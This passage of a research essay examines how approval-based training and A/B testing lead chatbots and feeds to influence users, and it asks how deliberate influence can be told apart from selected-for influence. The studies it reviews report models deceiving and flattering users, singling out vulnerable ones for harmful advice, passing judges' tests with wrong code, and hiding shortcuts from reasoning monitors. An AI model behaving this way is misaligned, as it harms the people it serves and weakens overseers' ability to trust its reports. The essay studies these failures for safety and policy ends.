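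The chatbot could also tell gameable users from others without a profile. When the opening message gave only subtle clues, it struggled to do so in conversations with one reply but had no trouble in those with two. When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, it could tell them apart only by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

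Half the users in these further tests were gameable, so mistaking other users for gameable ones lowered the average rating less than it would if gameable users were rare. If the same error rates applied to a population with 2% gameable users, about 93% of the harmful conversations would be with people who dislike them, so this behaviour would lower the average rating in the invented example. Rare vulnerable users may therefore be safer when a chatbot has little information that identifies them. For the same reason, user feedback carries a risk that annotator feedback mostly doesn't. A chatbot normally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share.

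### Longer conversations and filtered training data

Williams and colleagues also trained over conversations of up to ten steps. They found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. But training was unstable, and they conclude that their method was not good enough at learning over long horizons, so the result doesn't show that longer horizons are safe. The harmful behaviour they found comes from very short conversations, rather than from slow changes in a person's habits or beliefs.

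The researchers tried to prevent the harm by having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four main versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, one filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather. A filter can remove only the manipulation it detects, and training then reinforces whichever remaining replies get the best ratings. Filtering removed much of the problematic behaviour from the therapy and politics data, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

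Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data was not very effective either, even when they made up 75% of it, though it improved the chatbots' scores on standard safety tests. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem, since training on gameable feedback often had no effect on scores for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or toxic language. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores were the same as before training.

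### How far the simulated users resemble real ones

All the users in these experiments were language models instructed how to respond. The booking tool always failed, and risky choices tended to turn out well. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but argue that the danger is real if even a small minority of people give such feedback. That is a good reply to the objection that most people would not reward bad advice, but it leaves open how often real vulnerable people reward it and how reliably a chatbot could identify them from the way they write.

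Real feedback is also much scarcer. The simulated users rated every reply, but users of Meta's chatbot give a heart to only about 0.1% of its messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this figure. If gameable users received 2% of messages and reacted at the average rate, a million messages would yield about 20 hearts from them. But Han and colleagues trained on 100,000 replies with hearts, which would include about 2,000 from such users. A large company could therefore have enough data to learn a strong pattern in a small group.

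### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a user would give a reply a heart, based on up to ten turns of conversation. Like a click predictor, it predicts the user's immediate reaction, not how the user will change. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 using these estimates and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts each.

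| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The 28% increase is from 100 hearts per 100,000 prompts to about 128. The chatbots trained to get hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the larger weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason.

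People often leave a heart when a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. This correlation was learned in training. Even if saying goodbye had doubled the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would have raised the total number of hearts by only about 2%, so most of the 28% increase must have another explanation. Han and colleagues think the main cause was the more positive tone. The largest increases were in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

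The goodbyes don't look like long-term planning, because ending a conversation early gives up any approval or use that might have followed. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether users would stay. Users whose first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, so training a chatbot to collect hearts may not make people more likely to return. The A/B test shows that selection on real users' approval works, but it doesn't measure whether the users' beliefs or habits changed.

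### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because it had made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the harm, and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

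The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were made together, OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Agreeing with people can win immediate approval, so the model could have learned to do it without predicting any lasting effect on them.

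OpenAI's testing before release then failed to catch the problem. In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new version, and the company's automated evaluations generally looked good, although none of those it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. The measures in those A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and users' preferences between replies. Such tests share the weakness of the training reward, because a flattering model does well on both.

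OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help if people eventually tire of flattery. But long-term satisfaction also depends on habits and attachments that the chatbot can create, so the remedy could add an incentive to change users. In the toy example, the calm feed won a three-day test but lost when the test ran for four days.

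OpenAI also reports that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

Researchers can more easily test whether training on approval misleads real people when there is a correct answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They asked people to judge the models' output from before and after the training. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes.

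| Task | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the outputs were hardly more correct, but people approved them more often. On the question-answering task, the trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. On the programming task, training rewarded programs that passed their two easiest tests. The trained model produced incorrect programs that also passed all the tests its judges wrote. Wen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to predict those tests. However, the judges mostly wrote simple tests, so a program built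 to pass simple tests could succeed even if the AI had no model of the judges.

The experiment has serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model didn't see the stories, so it couldn't check whether an answer was right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults for the question task with the general reward model and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup, it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

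Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll also co-led the study of simulated thumbs ratings, but they dispute how strongly that incentive operates in ordinary RLHF. The people in the original study did approve more wrong answers, but the training had given the models little opportunity to earn reward by being right. This fits Wen and colleagues' own comparison, in which models trained directly on correctness gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong.

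### Adding a model of the audience

None of these studies compares selection with and without a model of the people giving approval. El and Zou (2025) come close in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini commented on them and chose one.

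In one version of the training, the model learned to imitate whichever message the majority chose. In the other, it also learned to predict what each person would say about the two messages. El and Zou then had trained and untrained models compete for the same audiences. The table shows how many percentage points above 50% the trained models' win rates were, averaged over the two models. The last column comes from direct contests between the two trained versions.

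| Task | Description of the audience | Selection alone | Selection and prediction | Advantage from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Biographies | 3.17 | 3.23 | 0.19 |
| Sales | Demographic profiles | 6.41 | 7.42 | 1.46 |
| Elections | Biographies | 3.29 | 3.96 | 1.16 |
| Elections | Demographic profiles | 4.75 | 6.00 | 1.18 |
| Social media | Biographies | 4.13 | 4.97 | 1.55 |
| Social media | Demographic profiles | 3.74 | 5.77 | 2.22 |

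Selection alone produced most of the improvement, and learning to predict the audience added up to about two points. That gain may understate what an audience model can do, because the trained models didn't use their predictions to choose between possible messages. It may also overstate it, because the comments gave the second version extra information about what the audience liked, which could help even without predicting reactions. The models learned how people respond to a message now, but not how it would change them.

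Some harmful content increased even though the models were told to be truthful. When biographies described the audience, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with selection alone and to 1.27% with selection and prediction. Disinformation in its social media posts rose from 1.66% to 3.97% and 4.79%, respectively, but in Llama's posts it fell from 7.78% to 6.64% and 5.53%. When demographic profiles described the audience instead, misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections still increased on average, but disinformation in elections did not.

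El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the version trained with both methods to the untrained one in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They didn't run this test on the version trained by selection alone, so the result can't show whether predicting the audience helped.

### Representations of the user inside a chatbot

A chatbot could have a user model even if nobody trained it to build one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for one in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity, on thousands of conversations in which a language model played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. On new conversations, the best probes identified these traits with 94 to 98% accuracy.

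To get these results, Chen and colleagues added an unfinished sentence in which the chatbot began to guess the trait, inviting a guess it might not otherwise make. But other probes, which read the network's activity at the end of the user's last message without that sentence, were still 91 to 96% accurate.

A probe's high accuracy may depend more on the conversations than on the chatbot. The conversations were generated with instructions to reflect the user's trait, which encourages obvious clues. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that researchers should compare a probe's accuracy with how accurately the same thing can be predicted from the input text alone. Garg applied this comparison to four well-known claims about what language models represent, including their users' demographics. Some claims held up, but for others the text largely explained the probe's results. High accuracy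 by itself therefore can't show whether a chatbot has worked out anything about its users.

Chen and colleagues got better evidence by changing the network's internal activity directly. They shifted it in the direction associated with a user trait, then asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on that trait. GPT-4 compared answers given under opposite settings, such as male and female, and matched them to the right settings 93 to 100% of the time. In one case, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers shifted the activity toward low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

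So an internal signal linked to the user's traits can affect the chatbot's answers. But forcing that signal to change doesn't show how much the chatbot relies on it in ordinary conversation. Traits such as age and income could also help a chatbot single out users, as a favourite colour did in the simulations, without letting it predict how a reply will change them.

Neither study shows whether such representations cause the manipulation that approval training produces. Chen and colleagues did not train their chatbot on gameable feedback, and Williams and colleagues varied what the chatbot read about a user, not its internal activity. Researchers could test this directly by combining the two methods. They could train a chatbot until it exploits gullible users, then change its internal representation of one of them from gullible to independent without changing the conversation. If the chatbot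 went back to giving good advice, its representation of the user would be a partial cause of the harm.

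## How to tell deliberate from selected-for influence, and why it matters

Suppose researchers changed a chatbot's internal representation of a gullible user, and the chatbot went back to giving good advice. They would know that the representation had affected the advice, but not whether the chatbot had encouraged the user's bad habit as a means to an end. To answer that, they need a definition of intent that applies to machines.

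### Definitions based on beliefs and goals

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intent for an agent that has beliefs about the effects of its actions and a *utility function*, which scores how good each outcome is for the agent. The agent intends an action if it had alternatives and expected none of them to score higher. We can find out what the agent was trying to affect by imagining that a particular outcome would be the same whatever it did. If an alternative would then be at least as good as the action it chose, affecting that outcome was a reason for the choice.

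For example, the planner with the toy user shows a neutral user sensational items, even though calm ones get more clicks today. The alternative of showing calm items until the user is hooked, and sensational ones afterwards, gets only 15 clicks over 30 days, because calm items never hook anyone. If the user instead got hooked at the same rate whatever the planner showed, this alternative would get 25.0 clicks, against 24.5 for always showing sensational items. The planner would then have no reason to show a neutral user sensational items, so hooking the user was part of its aim.

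The same test identifies side effects. Suppose a feed recommends an extreme article only because the reader will click on it today. If the reader were going to become more extreme anyway, the feed would still recommend that article, because a duller one wouldn't get the click. The feed therefore didn't intend to change the reader's views.

An agent can try to affect something without intending the result. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient survives, but does not intend the patient's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore count only the best result the action could have had as intended. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that this is too narrow. If we describe results in the toy example by the day on which the user gets hooked, the best result is a user who gets hooked on the first day.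 The definition then implies, absurdly, that the planner didn't intend to hook a user who held out until the fourth day. Ward and colleagues apply the test to specific outcomes, not just the best one, so hooking someone on the fourth day can also be intentional.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) summarises a definition of intent that Henry Ashton, a co-author, based on criminal law. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. The toy planner meets these conditions if it can observe who is hooked. But because the definition requires that the system can observe the result, it could excuse systems that steer people deliberately. In the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, the recommender that shifted users' preferences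 furthest never observed those preferences.

A feed might show everyone sensational items because a company chose that design in a 30-day A/B test. The feed has no beliefs about hooking anyone and foresees nothing, so it has no intent under these definitions.

Carroll and colleagues define intent more loosely in the 2023 paper. On their definition, a system intends a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They want to separate systems that reliably act on an incentive to influence people from systems that influence people by accident. Selected-for influence fits neither group well, because it can be reliable without being planned. Whether the definition covers the A/B-tested feed depends on how generously one reads "can be understood as".

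### Tests based on behaviour

Researchers usually can't read a system's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. They fix an outcome in advance, and if the system then changes what it does, the outcome was one of its reasons. They prove that this definition agrees with their belief-based one if the system does as well as possible in every altered environment and changes its behaviour only when doing so improves its score.

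They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, normally at the far right of each level. When researchers put the coin in front of an agent trained on these levels, the agent ignored it and ran to the end as usual, so getting the coin was not, by itself, why it ran to the right. Agents trained with coins in many places did go for the coin. Both kinds of agent were rewarded for reaching the coin, so knowing what training rewarded is not enough to know what a system intends.

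Carroll and colleagues describe a similar idea from Zachary Kenton and co-authors, who define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose sensational items stop hooking the toy user. A planner that learns this switches to calm items, while the A/B-tested feed keeps showing sensational ones.

But companies usually keep testing and changing their feeds. In the next 30-day test, the calm version gets 15 clicks per user and the sensational one gets 12, so the company switches to the calm version. The selected policy has now adapted too, and an observer who looked only before and after the test would see the same switch that the planner made. Ward and colleagues' test has the same problem. If users were going to get hooked anyway, a large enough A/B test would favour a version that shows neutral users calm items. The table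 shows whether each test would find that the system intended to hook the user.

| Test | Planner that estimates the user dynamics | Feed chosen by A/B test, then left alone | Same feed with repeated A/B tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its own beliefs, an alternative would be as good if the user got hooked anyway | Yes | No | No |
| It foresees and can observe the result | Yes, if it sees who is hooked | No | No |
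| We can understand it as planning | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| It behaves differently if the user will get hooked anyway | Yes, once it knows | No | Yes, after a new test |
| It behaves differently if its items no longer hook people | Yes, once it knows | No | Yes, after a new test |

The behavioural tests therefore give different results depending on whether "the system" means the feed alone or the feed together with the company's testing. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a very broad range of systems could count as having intent under their definition. The feed and the testing together do pursue clicks flexibly, but it is misleading to conclude from this that the feed contains a plan.

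A better way to separate the two is by what information the system needs before it changes. The planner can change as soon as it gets information that sensational items no longer hook people, even if it hasn't lost any clicks. An A/B test changes the feed only after users have responded to the versions. A Q-learner that observes who is hooked falls in between. It has to try a sensational item first, but if the item leaves a user neutral, it lowers its estimate for that item immediately, without waiting to see whether later clicks follow.

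### Testing a system without retraining it

This suggests stopping all training, introducing people who react differently, and observing what the system does. Successfully influencing new people would not be enough to show planning. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender polarised kinds of reader that were absent from its training, because its policy depended only on click counts. A more informative test would use readers who become more moderate when shown opposing articles. A recommender that had this information and used it to plan would drop its long run of opposing articles, while one with only a stored policy based on click counts would keep showing them whenever the counts resembled those in training.

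A system can change its behaviour during a session without planning, by following a stored rule such as "if the reader ignores left-wing articles, try right-wing ones". The evidence for planning is stronger if the system responds sensibly to a combination of facts that its training is unlikely to have covered.

Researchers can tell a language model that the situation has changed. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit, and it went on hinting if the user suggested an apple. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed and stopped hinting. GPT-4 received no training on the exchange between these versions, so it adapted without new feedback.

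The method can mislead, though. Ward and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the request added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the danger by naming the explosive in English. Telling a chatbot that an outcome is certain also gives it other information, so researchers need control sentences that mention the same subject without saying that the outcome is certain.

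This test would suit the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated thumbs up. A researcher could tell one of them that a gullible user's rating is already final. If the chatbot stopped encouraging the user's gambling, it was probably doing so to win approval. To test whether it was also trying to make the user gamble more, the researcher could separately tell it that encouragement makes this user gamble less. Both tests matter because a chatbot can aim for approval without aiming to change anyone. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a manipulative recommender intends people to watch its addictive videos, but that alone doesn't mean it intends to make them addicts.

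Internal evidence could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could look inside the chatbot, before it answers, for a prediction that one reply will make the person more dependent than another, then alter that prediction and see whether the answer changes. Carroll and colleagues warn in the 2023 paper that an AI system may divide the world into different concepts than people do. Its planning might then not look like planning to influence a mind, even if it has that effect.

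Researchers can also examine the training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If such measurements showed that a feed used more cliffhangers because users' later visits had reinforced them, that would be direct evidence of selected-for influence, though it would not rule out deliberate steering.

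### What a chatbot writes about its reasons

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer the easiest evidence of intent. Williams and colleagues gave a private scratchpad to a chatbot they had trained on therapy conversations in which 10% of users rewarded harmful advice. They compared its reasoning about two versions of the same user, one gullible and one independent.

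The reasoning almost never led the chatbot to reject the harmful behaviour. In its reasoning, the chatbot nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the situation, even in conversations written to make this as difficult as possible. It was often willing to deceive people, supposedly for their own benefit. Openly harmful motives with no mention of the user's welfare were rare. When the researchers confronted the chatbot about treating users differently, it tended to either end the conversation or admit that it tailored its replies.

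Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human tendency to build justifications for what one already wants to do. They suggest that the chatbot may have absorbed the justifications it gives to users and repeated them on the scratchpad. If the written reasoning reflected how the chatbot actually reached its answer, it would seem to be evidence of intent to manipulate. They draw no firm conclusion, because other research has found that language models' stated reasons may not reflect their actual reasoning.

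The training set-up is another reason for caution about the reasoning traces. The chatbot learned the harmful replies without a scratchpad, so written reasoning can't have been necessary for the behaviour, though the network could still have done something like planning internally. The traces are better evidence that training on replies can change how a model explains its behaviour than evidence of what caused those replies.

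Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

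If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation. The shortcuts were not attempts to influence users, but if a company penalised a chatbot for writing about such attempts, the same pressure could hide them.

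A model's reasoning can be uninformative even without such a penalty. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models on questions where a hint in the prompt pointed to a wrong answer that would earn a high reward. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 88% of responses exploited the hint without saying so. The figure fell to 6% when the researchers trained the models, before reinforcement learning, to admit when a hint had influenced them. This shows that models can be trained to report honestly, at least about hints that researchers can identify in advance. It would be harder to train a chatbot to report that it is influencing a user, because the trainers would first have to know when it is doing so.

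Google avoids training against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The same review reports that Argon can often evade such monitoring but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. Written reasoning may therefore reveal more about a long, complicated plan than about a single flattering reply, which a model can produce without writing anything first.

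### Selection can produce planners

Influence can be both planned and selected for, because training can reward a system for planning, especially when users differ in how they respond. Suppose half the neutral users have a 20% daily chance of getting hooked by sensational items, while the other half never get hooked. Over 30 days, a feed that shows everyone calm items gets 15 clicks per user, and one that shows everyone sensational items gets about 18.3. A feed that predicts which users will get hooked, and shows sensational items only to them, gets about 19.8. The last feed would win an A/B test, although nobody asked for a system that predicts how people change.

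If all users were alike, the prediction would bring no advantage over always showing sensational items. If there are only a few kinds of user, a stored rule for each works just as well. Planning becomes more useful as the kinds multiply and new ones appear, because each stored rule has to be learned by trial and error. The CoinRun agents fit this pattern, since those trained on varied levels adapted to where the coin was.

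Selection can also undo a safeguard. Carroll and colleagues mention in the 2023 paper that designers could hide an incentive from a system by deliberately giving it a wrong model, in which its outputs have no effect on parts of the user. In the toy example, a planner whose estimated chance of hooking the user is fixed at zero would lose a 30-day A/B test to one whose estimate is 2%. The company would then replace the safe planner with one that steers people, without having decided to steer them.

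Evidence from language models is suggestive but doesn't concern influence on users. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment at Anthropic in August 2026, in which researchers trained a version of Claude on tasks that rewarded cheating. On tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and refused, for instance, to help with a terrorist plot. But it would do such things if the researchers told it that it was being graded and made a grader clearly visible. Selection had therefore produced a model that responded to information about grading in situations very different from its training. The model may have worked out what the grader would reward, or the mention of grading may have triggered a learned habit.

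A chatbot has less to learn than a feed built from scratch, because it has already learned a great deal about how people react before training on approval begins.

The process also runs in reverse. In the simulation by Zhu, Qin and colleagues, a ranker that only predicted clicks came close to a planner's results after learning partly from the planner's records. A company could run a planner that needs a lot of computing power for a while, train a system that needs less to copy it, then switch the planner off. The copy would steer people in the same way without making the predictions that made the planner's steering deliberate.

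The same system can therefore influence users deliberately at one stage and through selected-for behavior at another. A test for planning applies only to the version tested, because the next round of training can change the result.

Whether influence is deliberate or selected-for still matters when choosing a remedy. Path-specific objectives stop a planner from scoring plans higher because they change people, but a company that then chooses between planners by monthly visits can bring the incentive back. Context swapping makes an outer loop less likely to reward influence, but it does not stop a planner that already plans weeks ahead from influencing users.

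### Manipulation without intent

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Carroll and colleagues quote Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" people's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. On this view, the A/B-tested feed does not manipulate anyone, since it has no intent. Its owner might, because a company that knows a version wins by exploiting compulsive users, and keeps it for that reason, does have intent.

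Marcia Baron's account is broader. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, manipulators don't have to be aware that they intend to manipulate. They need only intend some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. A company that wants more monthly visits and doesn't care why people return fits this description well. The feed itself fits less easily, because recklessness normally means ignoring a risk one could have considered.

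Kenton and co-authors leave intent out of their account of manipulation by language systems. They count a system as manipulating a person if the person's response benefits the system and the system either bypassed the person's rational deliberation, gave them a faulty mental state or brought repercussions on them. They acknowledge that this could include harmless cases, such as a story that plays on the reader's emotions.

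Carroll and colleagues give the main objection to dropping intent from the definition of manipulation. A system that is trying things at random might once do something covert and harmful that happens to earn a reward. Calling such an accident manipulation seems too broad. But this objection does not apply to selected-for influence, which recurs because training strengthened it. A definition could exclude accidents by requiring that training or selection has kept the behaviour because of its effect on people. It would then cover the A/B-tested feed without attributing a plan to it.

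Defenders of the intent requirement can reply that this makes "manipulation" mean any harmful pattern that is profitable. We don't say that a slippery floor manipulates people into falling, even if the owner leaves it slippery to save money. That is a fair objection to the word, but the owner is still responsible for the floor. Likewise, who is responsible for a harmful feed doesn't depend on whether the feed counts as a manipulator.

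Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make this separation precise. Their degree of blameworthiness does not depend on intent. For an action and a cheaper or costlier alternative, it is

δ × (N − C)/N

where δ is how much the action raised the probability of the bad outcome, C is the extra cost of the alternative (zero if it costs no more), and N is larger the less one thinks that cost excuses. Always showing sensational items raises the chance of hooking a toy user within 30 days from zero to almost 1. If we count the 9.5 lost clicks as the cost of the calm policy, the company's blameworthiness is about 0.9 when N is 95 and about 0.5 when N is 19. The formula doesn't settle how far lost revenue should excuse a company, but it makes the disagreement explicit. Whether the feed had a plan does not enter into it.

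The formula can use the probabilities that the agent should have had instead of those it actually believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply this standard to a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings about patients with a heart condition. A company that runs month-long retention tests but never checks what kind of habit the winning version creates is in a similar position. If the system is a planner, an investigator may also find that it predicted the harm, which would make it harder to plead ignorance.

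Blame for selected-for influence is often hard to assign because many people are involved. One team writes the variants, another sets the length of the test and a third launches the winner. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same difficulty with fishermen who together exhaust a stock of fish. Each fisherman can bear little blame, because his restraint alone would have changed almost nothing, but the group is almost fully to blame because it could have acted differently. They leave open how to divide that blame among the members. The group's blame is a reason to hold a company responsible as a whole instead of searching for one engineer who intended the result.

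### "Objective" or "effect" in the EU AI Act

Laws also differ in whether they require intent. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American law on deceptive trading practices doesn't require intent either, though courts treat it as important evidence.

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) quotes the European Parliament's June 2023 version, which covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective to or the effect of materially ..." people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique also appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and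 causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Under the Act adopted in 2024, either the objective or the effect is still enough to meet the distortion condition.

The word "effect" seems to cover selected-for influence, because the feed's owner doesn't have to aim at distorting anyone's behaviour. But the ban also uses the word "purposefully", and it is unclear whether a technique that emerged from an A/B test is purposefully manipulative. Franklin and colleagues propose interpreting the word using Carroll and colleagues' loose definition of intent and Ashton's four conditions. Ashton's conditions require the system to foresee the result, so the ban wouldn't cover a feed that hooks people without predicting it, unless its techniques were also subliminal. If a court instead looked for a purpose in the company's decision to keep the feed, the ban could apply.

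Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, does not contain the word "purposefully", so it is easier to apply to a chatbot that learns to single out people who reward bad advice. The Parliament's version included vulnerabilities due to "known or predicted personality traits", which could have covered gullibility. The adopted version covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

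Both rules concern behaviour. Franklin and colleagues wanted the Act to protect preferences too, because a system might change what people want long before they act differently. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, has a related worry. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but Krook considers it unlikely to stop a chatbot used for therapy from worsening someone's state of mind over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook also cites growing evidence that telling users they are talking to a machine can increase their trust, so such labels may not help.

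To prove such an effect, a regulator needs to know how the same people would have behaved without the system. Outsiders rarely know this, but a company that selects its feed by A/B test has already assigned people at random to different versions and recorded what they did. If the tests ran long enough, the records the company used to choose a harmful version could also show how that version changed people's behaviour, even if nothing in the system predicted the change.
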